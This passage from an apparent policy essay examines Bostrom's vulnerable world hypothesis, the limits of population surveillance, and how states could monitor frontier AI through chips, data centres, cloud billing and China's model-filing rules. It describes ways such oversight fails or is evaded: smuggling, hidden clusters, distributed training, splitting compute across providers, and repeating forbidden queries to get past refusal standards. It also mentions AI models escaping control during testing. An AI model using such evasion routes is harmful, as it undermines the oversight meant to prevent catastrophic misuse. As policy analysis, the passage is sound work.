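That chance depends on the whole monitoring chain. Compare two imaginary states, with deciding and enforcing combined into a single step:

| | Detects | Reports truthfully | Acts on reports | Chance of a penalty | Expected penalty |
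|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watchful state | 90% | 50% | 40% | 0.18 | 9 |
| Reliable state | 50% | 90% | 90% | 0.405 | 20.25 |

The watchful state detects nearly twice as much cheating as the reliable state, but companies there still cheat because they expect to gain 10 and lose only 9. Companies in the reliable state comply because they would expect to lose about 20. Even perfect detection would only raise the watchful state's chance of imposing a penalty to 0.2, at which companies would break even by cheating. The state would do better to act on half of its reports instead of 40 per cent, which would raise the chance to 0.225 and make cheating unprofitable.

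The condition also has a threshold, so a state could improve its detection for years without seeing any change in behaviour, because companies would still expect to gain from cheating. In practice, companies have different gains from cheating and different attitudes to risk, so compliance would rise more gradually than in the example.

Raising the penalty may cost less than better monitoring, but it works only if the company can pay. In the watchful state, a penalty of 56 would be enough. If the most a company can lose is 30, however, the chance of a penalty has to exceed one in three. Becker also reports a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to a higher chance of punishment than to a harsher punishment, although he knew of no prominent theory that explained why. And a fine imposed after a catastrophe does not help the victims.

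Catching every offender would cost too much, so Becker asks how many offences a society should tolerate. That question makes sense for tax evasion, but it is much harder to apply to a technology that would let one person kill millions, particularly if that person does not mind being caught.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom asks what could protect civilisation from such a technology.

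Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery were enough. Physicists in one country after another would have discovered the method, no government could have confiscated all the glass, and somebody would have destroyed a city.

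Bostrom's argument has four steps:

1. Technological development continues.
2. At some point it produces capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has left its "semi-anarchic default condition".
3. Other measures, such as stopping research or changing people's motives, cannot give general protection.
4. General protection therefore requires much stronger preventive policing and global governance.

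The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim about where technology leads, while the claims about protection concern what to do if it is true. "Devastation" means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom estimates that 15 per cent is more than double the share of the population killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined.

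Bostrom describes today's world as being in a "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group in their territory from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. States also have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with each other when their vital security interests are at stake. Finally, people's motives vary widely. Many act from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Existing police states are in this condition as much as democracies are, since no government can prevent every murder.

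### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could devastate civilisation, and they call for different remedies.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Who causes the harm | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes": almost anyone can destroy a city | Individuals or small groups with rare, destructive motives | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | "Safe first strike": whoever attacks first survives | States and other powerful actors with strong incentives | Global governance |
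| 2b | "Worse global warming": ordinary activity heats the planet by 15 or 20°C | A great many actors, each doing slight damage | Regulation, with global governance to stop states free-riding |
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment destroys the planet | Well-meaning people who misjudge the danger | More caution and better risk assessment |

Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario is the closest to textbook free-riding. He guesses that half the world's people might take a damaging action to save less than 1 per cent of their annual income. Intensive surveillance is mostly unnecessary in this case because emissions take years to build up, a government can punish polluters afterwards, and it doesn't matter if a few escape. Preventing free-riding requires close monitoring only when the harmful behaviour is hard to observe, or when the damage comes too fast for anyone to correct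 it.

In the easy nukes scenario, by contrast, a single missed attacker can destroy a city, and with a pathogen a single attacker might kill billions. Policing one country well would do little to prevent that. Suppose each of 195 states independently had a 99 per cent chance of stopping everyone in its territory who wanted to release such a pathogen. The chance that all of them succeeded would be 0.99^195, or about 14 per cent. Bostrom therefore argues that it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the necessary controls, including a state that refused them out of respect for privacy.

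Rivalry can also lead powerful actors to risk accidents they would otherwise take care to avoid. Before the first atomic test, scientists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not. Nine years later they miscalculated the yield of the Castle Bravo test, which was 15 megatons instead of the expected 6. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the earlier calculation had shown a 1 per cent chance of destroying all life, and ten more years of study could have settled the matter. The project's leaders might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Bostrom treats this as a problem of incentives between powerful actors, like safe first strike, and sees the same danger in a race to build superintelligent AI. The leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its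 lead to someone more reckless.

Domestic surveillance alone does not change such incentives. If two rival governments could each see everything their own citizens do, each would still gain by striking first and would still fear that the other was about to. In the enforcement condition, *F* is zero because no authority stands above the two governments to impose a penalty, so raising the chance of detection leaves the expected penalty at zero.

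Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control could even make this kind of danger worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Stronger control might also help indirectly, for instance by making arms treaties easier to verify. He considers a harmful overall effect at least as plausible as a helpful one, unless states also have a reliable way to settle their disputes.

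### Why Bostrom turns to policing

Less drastic measures would help against some dangers. Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology as unrealistic and ruinously expensive, but favours slowing particularly dangerous research and speeding up protective research. A government can restrict some materials, but not ones as common as glass, and threats of punishment do not deter people who are willing to die.

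Reducing the number of people with destructive motives would achieve surprisingly little. Suppose nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, and every tenfold range between one and a million is equally likely. If a million people were willing and able to attack, devastation would be certain. If a campaign to change their minds halved that number, the probability would fall only to

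log(500,000) / log(1,000,000) = 95 per cent.

Bostrom reasons the same way and suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from easy mass destruction by 5 or 10 per cent.

That leaves stopping attackers before they act. Bostrom illustrates what this could involve with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck-worn "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI analyses the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate body parts, and machines and people monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways a government could use the system.

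The cost of monitoring everyone might not be prohibitive. Bostrom supposes that the price falls to about US$140 per person per year, and calculates that monitoring the whole world would then cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be roughly $1.1 trillion, which was about 0.8 per cent of world GDP after adjusting for local prices, but 1.2 per cent at market exchange rates. Bostrom thinks the system could pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. But the $140 is an assumption about future prices, with no breakdown of equipment and staff costs, and many false positives would raise the total.

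Waiting until a black ball appears before building a surveillance system would be cheaper still, but Bostrom doubts there would be time. A laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain how to misuse it the next, but a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. A government could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it is risky even if nobody intends to put the system into full use.

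Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis provides one reason for stronger policing and global governance, which other reasons may outweigh. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance because they are already well known, and offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments. His argument is therefore not a plan for universal surveillance. Ćirković (2024), in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, criticises some of these ideas but defends Bostrom on this point, noting that Bostrom's measures become more severe only as the threat does.

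Still, Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. He tells readers with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental change in those areas may be the only general protection.

Bostrom's argument supports only the ability to stop, with extreme reliability, acts that almost everyone condemns. A government that is good at finding its critics may lack that ability.

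### How many people want a catastrophe?

Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that many people want to cause mass destruction. Terrorists usually want something else, and a government can sometimes negotiate with them. A cult that wants to end the world will not negotiate, but Brewer expects such cults to be small and less competent. Brewer also notes that terrible attacks already seem feasible and that some people would like to carry them out, yet the attacks still don't happen. Perhaps they are harder than they look, or existing policing works better than people realise.

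Bostrom's reply relies on the size of the world's population. If just over one person in a million would attack and could not be deterred, which Bostrom finds plausible, the world has more than 8,000 such people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. But one in a million is a guess, and it matters less than how hard the technology is to use. Bostrom concedes that if five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years. Brewer's objection is therefore fairly strong for the bomb but weak for the pathogen.

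Ćirković adds that the number of such people is not fixed, and that oppressive surveillance could increase it. This "Ye Wenjie effect" is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* whose suffering in the Cultural Revolution leads her to invite an alien invasion. A novel is poor evidence of how often this happens, and Ćirković gives no estimate. If Bostrom is right that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk only slightly, doubling it should increase the risk only slightly too. The effect would matter more if it turned people with rare skills, like the scientist in the novel, into attackers.

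### Could defences be cheaper?

Some critics would rather protect people from dangerous technologies than monitor everyone who might use them. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most dangers have technological antidotes. For example, cheap vaccines and better protective equipment could defeat an engineered disease without monitoring every laboratory. Faster progress could also reduce the time people are unprotected. If a danger would appear in year 10 and its antidote in year 20, doubling the speed of progress would cut the gap from ten years to five, although the danger would arrive in year 5.

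A reader of the essay objected that Bostrom defines a black ball as a technology that devastates civilisation by default, so the definition already assumes that masks and vaccines will fail. This is correct about the definition, but it leaves open whether any real technology fits it. Nielsen points out that nobody can test Bostrom's hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies and the danger of each depends on what else exists. Fire, for example, is less of a threat to a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade. But Nielsen also warns against trusting intuition here. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off.

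The evidence from biology gives some support to Bostrom. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers have the advantage in this field because a pathogen copies itself while scientists look for a cure, and many viruses still have none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study that finds the same advantage at present and adds that AI may increase it. But the report treats the general balance between attack and defence as uncertain, partly because AI developed for defence may also help attackers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that speeding up defences may be hopeless if some technologies are much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against.

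Ćirković would intervene earlier, by mapping which technologies lead to which others so that researchers can avoid the dangerous ones. Bostrom's preference for protective research depends on some foresight of this kind. But an attacker might also use a detailed map to find dangerous technologies, and Bostrom notes that risk assessment can itself spread dangerous information.

### When surveillance is itself a danger

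A world government with the powers Bostrom describes could itself cause a catastrophe. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that states and empires, rather than lone attackers, have come closest to Bostrom's threshold for devastation. It estimates that the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, and that the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's. A global state would need to crush dissent to stay in power, and would want powerful weapons to deter rebels. The Mongols had no modern surveillance, so these examples show how destructive rulers can be, but not how much more destructive surveillance would make them.

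Brewer adds that relying on one system creates a single point of failure. People who want to cause harm would try to get jobs running it, and everyone else might neglect other precautions because they believed it worked.

Bostrom accepts much of this. He acknowledges that better social control could protect despots from rebellion, and that a captured world government might never allow a better alternative, making tyranny last. He also describes governments killing large parts of their own populations as a form of civilisational vulnerability. His main reply is that careful design could reduce the danger. The system might need permission from several independent bodies to operate, and officials might see only the information that a particular decision required. Bostrom also suggests that a system built calmly might be safer than one built in panic after an attack, but admits that even a well-run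 system could inspire copies without the same safeguards.

Nielsen similarly hopes for "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing people at least as much liberty as they have now. Nielsen notes that Apple knows far more about its customers than the Stasi knew about most East Germans, and seems to have done them much less harm. But Apple has no secret police. Nielsen does not yet have a design for such surveillance, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* still lists how to build surveillance with little risk of abuse as a question researchers need to answer.

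Both Bostrom and Brewer allow for monitoring far less extensive than a camera around every neck. Bostrom suggests practical measures such as tracking key biological materials and equipment, checking the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories, and protecting whistleblowers. A government could allow a few closely monitored companies to make DNA for customers, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. This would protect only against certain dangers, and perhaps only for a time, but it would mean watching a few suppliers instead of billions of people.

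## What a state has to be able to see

Frontier AI, like made-to-order DNA, depends on a few suppliers. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips. These come from a handful of factories and run in very large buildings. A government that worries about dangerous AI can therefore watch hardware as well as people. Surveillance states have mostly practised watching people, which has little in common with watching hardware.

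### Searching a population

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, doubt that AI will ever let a government pick out its opponents from a whole population. A prediction system gives each person a risk score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the police act. A low threshold catches more real threats but also more innocent people, who may turn against the government, while a high one misses more threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "autocrat's calibration dilemma".

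The dilemma is worst when threats are rare. Suppose that 100 people in a population of one million are real threats, and that a test is right 99 per cent of the time about both threats and innocent people. It flags

0.99 × 100 = 99 real threats

and

0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 innocent people.

Fewer than one in 100 of the people it flags is a threat. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that better AI can only move the trade-off around, and that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic. But the arithmetic does change if the test improves, or if the police check people again before acting:

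| Method | Real threats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 99% accurate | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| One test, 99.99% accurate | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| One test, 99.999% accurate | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| Two independent tests, each 99% accurate | 98 | 100 | 49% |
| Three independent tests, each 99% accurate | 97 | 1 | 99% |

False alarms stop outnumbering real ones once the share of innocent people wrongly flagged falls to the share of threats in the population, here one in 10,000. So the claim is mathematically too strong. Each further test also misses a few real threats, so a trade-off remains, but it could become small enough for a government to accept.

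The table assumes that a second test makes different mistakes from the first, but in practice both may flag the same innocent people. A virologist's purchases, reading and emails could all resemble those of someone planning an attack. If the second test also flagged one in five of the people wrongly flagged by the first, about 2,000 innocent people would remain on the list alongside the 98 threats.

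Human reviewers could sort out the false alarms, though Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that this would create a bottleneck. In a country of 1.4 billion people, the 99 per cent test would flag about 14 million. At ten hours per case and 1,800 working hours per officer a year, investigating them all would take about 79,000 officers a year. A large police state could spare that many. False alarms do more political damage if the police detain everyone flagged than if they only investigate them.

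Anastasopoulos and Lian have better arguments than the arithmetical one. People change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for. Protesters in Hong Kong, for example, used masks, umbrellas and laser pointers against cameras. A model that was 99.99 per cent accurate on last year's data may therefore do much worse this year. The police would find it hard to know, because if someone they flagged never attacks anyone, they cannot tell whether the alarm was false or the person changed plans.

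Would-be mass murderers are harder to detect than dissidents because mass murderers are probably much rarer. If they make up one in a million people, as Bostrom guesses, the 99 per cent test would flag about 10,000 innocent people for every attacker. The police could not safely shorten the list by raising the threshold if a single missed attacker could release a pandemic.

Surveillance works much better on people the state already suspects. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can confirm the identity of someone whose picture is on file and help officers sort through leads. They consider this a different task from judging millions of people the police know nothing in particular about.

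### Why large data centres are easier to find

There are far fewer data centres than people. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts. With 1,325 sites, a check that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them would raise about 13 false alarms, and inspectors could visit each flagged site. The estimate is from 2023 and probably too low, because it misses many sites in China and many that companies run for themselves, but even ten times as many sites would produce only about 130 false alarms.

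Large data centres also have trouble hiding their heat. Researchers measure their size in H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of one H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, although the building might cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 43 per cent of larger ones, so the combination stands out on satellite images. Smaller sites blend in:

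| Size (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A huge site that is difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually heavy cooling equipment for the building's size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

One automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Electricity records give another clue, because a data centre draws roughly the same power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and large refrigerated buildings. A 0.1-megawatt data centre is also hard to single out among millions of customers of similar size.

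All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, and recommends tracking the chips instead of the buildings.

Tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre. A government with none of these companies on its territory would need the cooperation of governments that have them, however closely it watched its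 own citizens.

Chips already sold are harder to trace. Using public sources, the research group Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It found the buildings that house about 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after more work. If those were all H100s and one owner could gather them, they would fill ten sites of 100,000 chips each.

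### What smuggling reveals

American controls on chip exports are the best real test of whether a government can track AI hardware. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for authorising chips over mobile networks, points out that the controls govern sales but do not verify where the chips end up. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia for almost three years. In October 2026, the authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server company over the alleged diversion of servers worth $300 million. In both cases, investigators reconstructed the routes from shipping and payment records long after the chips had gone.

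Inspections have not always helped. US prosecutors accuse three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of setting up non-working replicas in place of servers they had already shipped to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the replicas had manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one of the men posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. According to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), in December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth defendant, who allegedly used his own companies to hide that the orders were for a firm called Megaspeed and customers in China. A court has yet to test these allegations.

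Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. *5G CATS* cites an estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At about that time, 16 H100 chips cost around $500,000, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary. At that price, $1 billion would buy

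1,000,000,000 / 31,250 = 32,000 chips.

Smuggled chips probably cost more, which would make the number smaller, and they may have gone to many buyers. But 32,000 chips is above Barnett's lower figure for training a frontier model, so a leak of this size matters.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was taking place. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) argues that the company grew by selling to anyone, without needing to know where its chips ended up. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which is in charge of US export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. So the United States lost track of strategically important hardware despite having some of the world's most capable intelligence agencies. General monitoring capacity does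 little good unless a team with enough staff is specifically responsible for tracking the chips.

Smuggling could also make it harder for the Chinese government to restrict dangerous training if it later wanted to. Barnett notes that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, so Beijing would have to find hardware that its owners had acquired in secret.

### Checking where chips are and what they do

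A trusted server can help verify a chip's location by timing the chip's reply to a message. A secret cryptographic key in the chip lets it reply in a way that another chip cannot imitate. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending the message, the message and reply have together travelled at most about 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server.

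A slow answer proves much less, since the owner can add a delay. An inspector who allows for slow internet routes can also mistake a distant chip on a fast private line for a nearby one. The method fails if a smuggler controls the server, or if the chip is still sitting unconnected in a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald nevertheless rate it as highly effective, though their ratings are judgements, not the results of field tests. They estimate that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is very little for the chip industry.

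By late 2026, chip tracking was close to wider use. Developers had built a basic prototype for the H100, and Nvidia was working on its own version. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) says that, according to congressman Bill Foster, the company told him it could implement tracking, even as its industry association called such requirements "potentially infeasible". In December, Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* reported that Nvidia would make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that a defence bill then before Congress would require businesses to track their chips.

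Inspectors can also ask to see the chips, provided the owner doesn't have time to prepare. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to an American proposal for "periodic" inspections because owners could move incriminating equipment before the visit. Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an embassy or another official office. If a company had secretly sold 100 of its 1,000 chips, a request for 20 would include at least one missing chip with a probability of about

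1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88 per cent.

Random sampling helps inspectors more than it helps police searching a population. If a company diverts many chips, checking a small random sample will probably reveal it, whereas questioning 20 people at random will almost never catch a lone attacker.

Someone who rents chips from a cloud company does not need to own any. The company knows who pays the bill, and it can estimate how much computing each customer has done:

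operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak used × seconds.

An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. A customer who uses 1,000 of them at 40 per cent of peak speed for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) performs about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed treaties whose ceilings for a single training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, so this customer could exceed the strictest. But if the customer divided the work equally among four cloud companies, each would count less than 10²⁴. To detect the total, the companies would have to share their records, as banks do to detect fraud. They would also have to verify the customer's identity, but a well-funded buyer can set up a front company with a plausible need for the chips.

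A bill shows how much computing a customer bought, but not what it was for. To find out, inspectors could measure the chips' power use and network traffic, or they could make the developer declare a training run and then rerun parts of it themselves to see whether the results match. Barnett describes the chip-based versions of these checks as early work, not yet robust enough to withstand attacks by a state. If inspectors could not trust the checks, the last resort would be to switch the chips off and verify that they stayed off, which would also stop all the harmless work done on them.

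Checks on declared sites do not reveal secret ones. Avellar and Grunewald recall that nuclear inspectors in the 1980s relied heavily on visits to known facilities, which is partly why they missed Iraq's secret weapons programme.

### How AI drops out of sight

Even perfect tracking of large data centres would become less useful over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Barnett, who helped write the draft treaty, cites estimates that the amount needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and efficiency improves threefold a year, after four years it takes

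100,000 / 3⁴ = 1,235 chips.

If efficiency improves sixtyfold, after two years it takes

100,000 / 60² = 28 chips.

The requirement would fall below 10,000 chips, roughly the fewest that satellites can detect, after just over two years in the slow case and less than seven months in the fast one. More efficient chips would make the hardware even harder to detect because they use less power for the same computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the improvement in performance per watt at about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, hardware equivalent to 1,235 H100s would draw only about 0.2 megawatts after four years, about as much as an ordinary commercial building.

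The gap between 3 and 60 is too wide to predict from these figures when monitoring would fail. The sixtyfold estimate comes from a blog post about "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly it gets cheaper to match earlier models. Companies at the frontier tend to spend such savings on building better models, so their own training runs may stay large and visible. Governments would then still see the newest models being trained but lose track of who was training equivalents of older ones, which would be a problem only if the older models were already dangerous.

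Distributed training could weaken monitoring sooner. It splits one training run among separate sites, so 20 hidden clusters of 5,000 chips could in principle do the work of one cluster of 100,000. Moving data between sites is slow, but large companies and small groups are publishing ways to reduce the need for it. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of clusters they do not monitor, or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Barnett thinks competent evaders might get round the traffic checks.

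Controlling a trained model is much harder than controlling its training, because the model can run on a few chips. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody has found a way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy, and if the developer publishes the model, thousands of people may download it. If open-weight models stay about three months behind closed ones, a government might have only three months after a dangerous capability first appears before it spreads to anyone with suitable hardware.

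However, a few chips can run only a few copies of a model at once. Running thousands of copies to do AI research would still take a large cluster, and Barnett accepts that governments might already be monitoring clusters of that size. But one copy might be enough for someone who wanted help with a biological weapon. Barnett therefore argues for preventing the training of catastrophically dangerous models instead of trying to contain them afterwards. He also proposes selling small customers cloud access to chips so that the hardware stays in large data centres.

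### When specialised monitoring is enough

As long as dangerous training takes more than about 10,000 chips and developers do not publish the results, a government can do most of the monitoring with factory records, electricity data, cloud companies' accounts and trained inspectors. A democracy can have all of these, and street cameras add almost nothing. Surveillance of people could help with keeping track of AI researchers. Barnett suggests tracking and interviewing them, since few people can advance the frontier and a government that recruited many of them for a secret project might attract attention. Surveillance also works best on small groups whose names the state already knows, and these researchers are such a group.

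But if a dangerous model can run on a few chips and anyone can download it, the state has to search ordinary homes and offices. If few of them hold such a model, false alarms will again far outnumber real finds. Police can at least enter a building and see what is there, which they cannot do with someone's intentions, and a state with dense surveillance and many officers would check the flagged buildings faster than most states could. The owners could still move a few computers elsewhere before the police arrived, or run the model on rented chips abroad.

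## How governments watch AI developers in 2026

A company has to train a dangerous model and choose to publish it before the police can find it in someone's home. In *Why China Will Rule AI*, Gardels (2026) argues that China's government can control such choices and that open societies cannot. Gardels writes that the Communist Party's authority is intact and its power is "easily used and nearly impossible ever to lose". In the West, by Gardels's account, scientists' warnings have no effect, legislators are slow, and executives who ask for regulation look as if they want a cartel. President Trump has called the worries a "hoax". Gardels sees no Western institution that could control an AI system that escapes its limits, so open societies can at best hope that the companies slow down by themselves.

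This is mostly an argument about despotic power, the ability to act without negotiating. Such power is no help against a danger that officials haven't noticed. For China to have the advantage Gardels describes, three things should be true:

- Chinese officials find out about dangerous models and accidents sooner than Western officials do.
- Chinese officials can stop a model, and Western officials cannot.
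- Chinese officials use that power against catastrophic risks as well as political content.

### From filing to launch in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the Party's main internet regulator. Its first two AI regulations, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) recounts, dealt with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and focused on AI's role in creating and spreading content online. Later rules applied similar tools to chatbots. A company that wants to offer one to the Chinese public now goes through roughly these steps:

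1. It tests the model against an official standard that covers bias, privacy violations and political content.
2. It files the results and key details of the system with the CAC, usually through a provincial office.
3. Officials review the filing and question the model, and they can refuse to let the service launch.
4. Once the service is running, the company checks users' identities. Since September 2025 it must also label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata.
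5. When the system changes, the company updates its filing, and a major change can lead to another security review.

Anastasopoulos and Lian trace the registry of algorithms to March 2022, when the CAC began to require filings from large platforms whose recommendations could affect "public opinion" or "social mobilization". Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were among the first. The regulator therefore knows something about how these systems work as well as what they produce. That knowledge is valuable because no team of officials could read the more than 140 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) that AI products in China were processing each day by June 2026.

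But these steps start only when a company plans a public launch, because the generative AI rules of 2023 exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory can train a frontier model, let its own engineers use it as an agent and test its hacking ability before it has to file with the CAC. The review before launch cannot prevent the model from escaping during those tests.

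The pass mark also suits censorship better than catastrophe. Under the technical standard of 2024, a model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse. Suppose that each attempt at a forbidden question has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting an answer. Someone who tries 20 times then gets at least one answer with a probability of

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 per cent.

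One useful answer about a pathogen might be enough for an attacker, so it could do far more harm than a few rude remarks about a government's leaders. An early draft of the standard mentioned biological weapons and deception by AI as long-term risks, but the first draft of the more authoritative national standard based on that standard left them out.

### Which dangers worry the security minister

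In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote about AI's dangers in a magazine that the CAC publishes. Gardels quotes Chen's list of dangers to show where China will set limits. It begins with "hostile forces" who use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours, which Chen calls a direct threat to political, institutional and ideological security. Chen then lists cyberattacks, giving the American models Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples, and then espionage. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) also reports Chen's concerns about foreign restrictions on technology, laws that lag behind AI, and the use of algorithms in war. China Daily's account mentions neither biological weapons nor loss of human control over AI.

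Such a list is to be expected from Chen's ministry, which hunts spies and subversives. The proposed remedies are more informative, because a minister would be unlikely to ask for measures that China already had in working order. Chen wants a supervision platform that would monitor AI risks and give early warning, closer coordination between departments, and stronger security reviews. Hengesbaugh, in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, also quotes Chen's call to speed up special laws on AI research, development, application and supervision.

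Hengesbaugh, a lawyer, still finds the article reassuring. A one-party state has little tolerance for AI that gets out of control, and a developer whose agent hacked a government agency would have good reason to fear the existing cybersecurity and espionage laws. That fear is a real deterrent, though it relies on punishment after the event and is strongest for harms that threaten the Party. Chen also wants China to move fast, and describes innovation as the "primary driving force" and security as the "baseline requirement" (translated by Cowhig, 2026, in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*).

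Other Chinese institutions pay more attention to catastrophe. In a commentary reported by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote that the second version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025, was meant to protect the long-term survival of humanity as well as national security and social stability. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in a new roadmap for technical standards. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping made his first known public reference to "loss of control" over AI. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* cautions that "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control and a preference for domestic technology. By September the CAC itself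 was flagging loss of control and biological risks, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI.

Little of this is binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the framework's first version as more like a declaration of goals and principles. In October 2025, China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, promising better risk monitoring, but according to *AI Safety in China #23*, the article created no new binding obligations. Chinese officials discuss catastrophic risk, increasingly at the highest levels, but the checks a company must pass before launch mainly concern content.

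### What Western governments can see and stop

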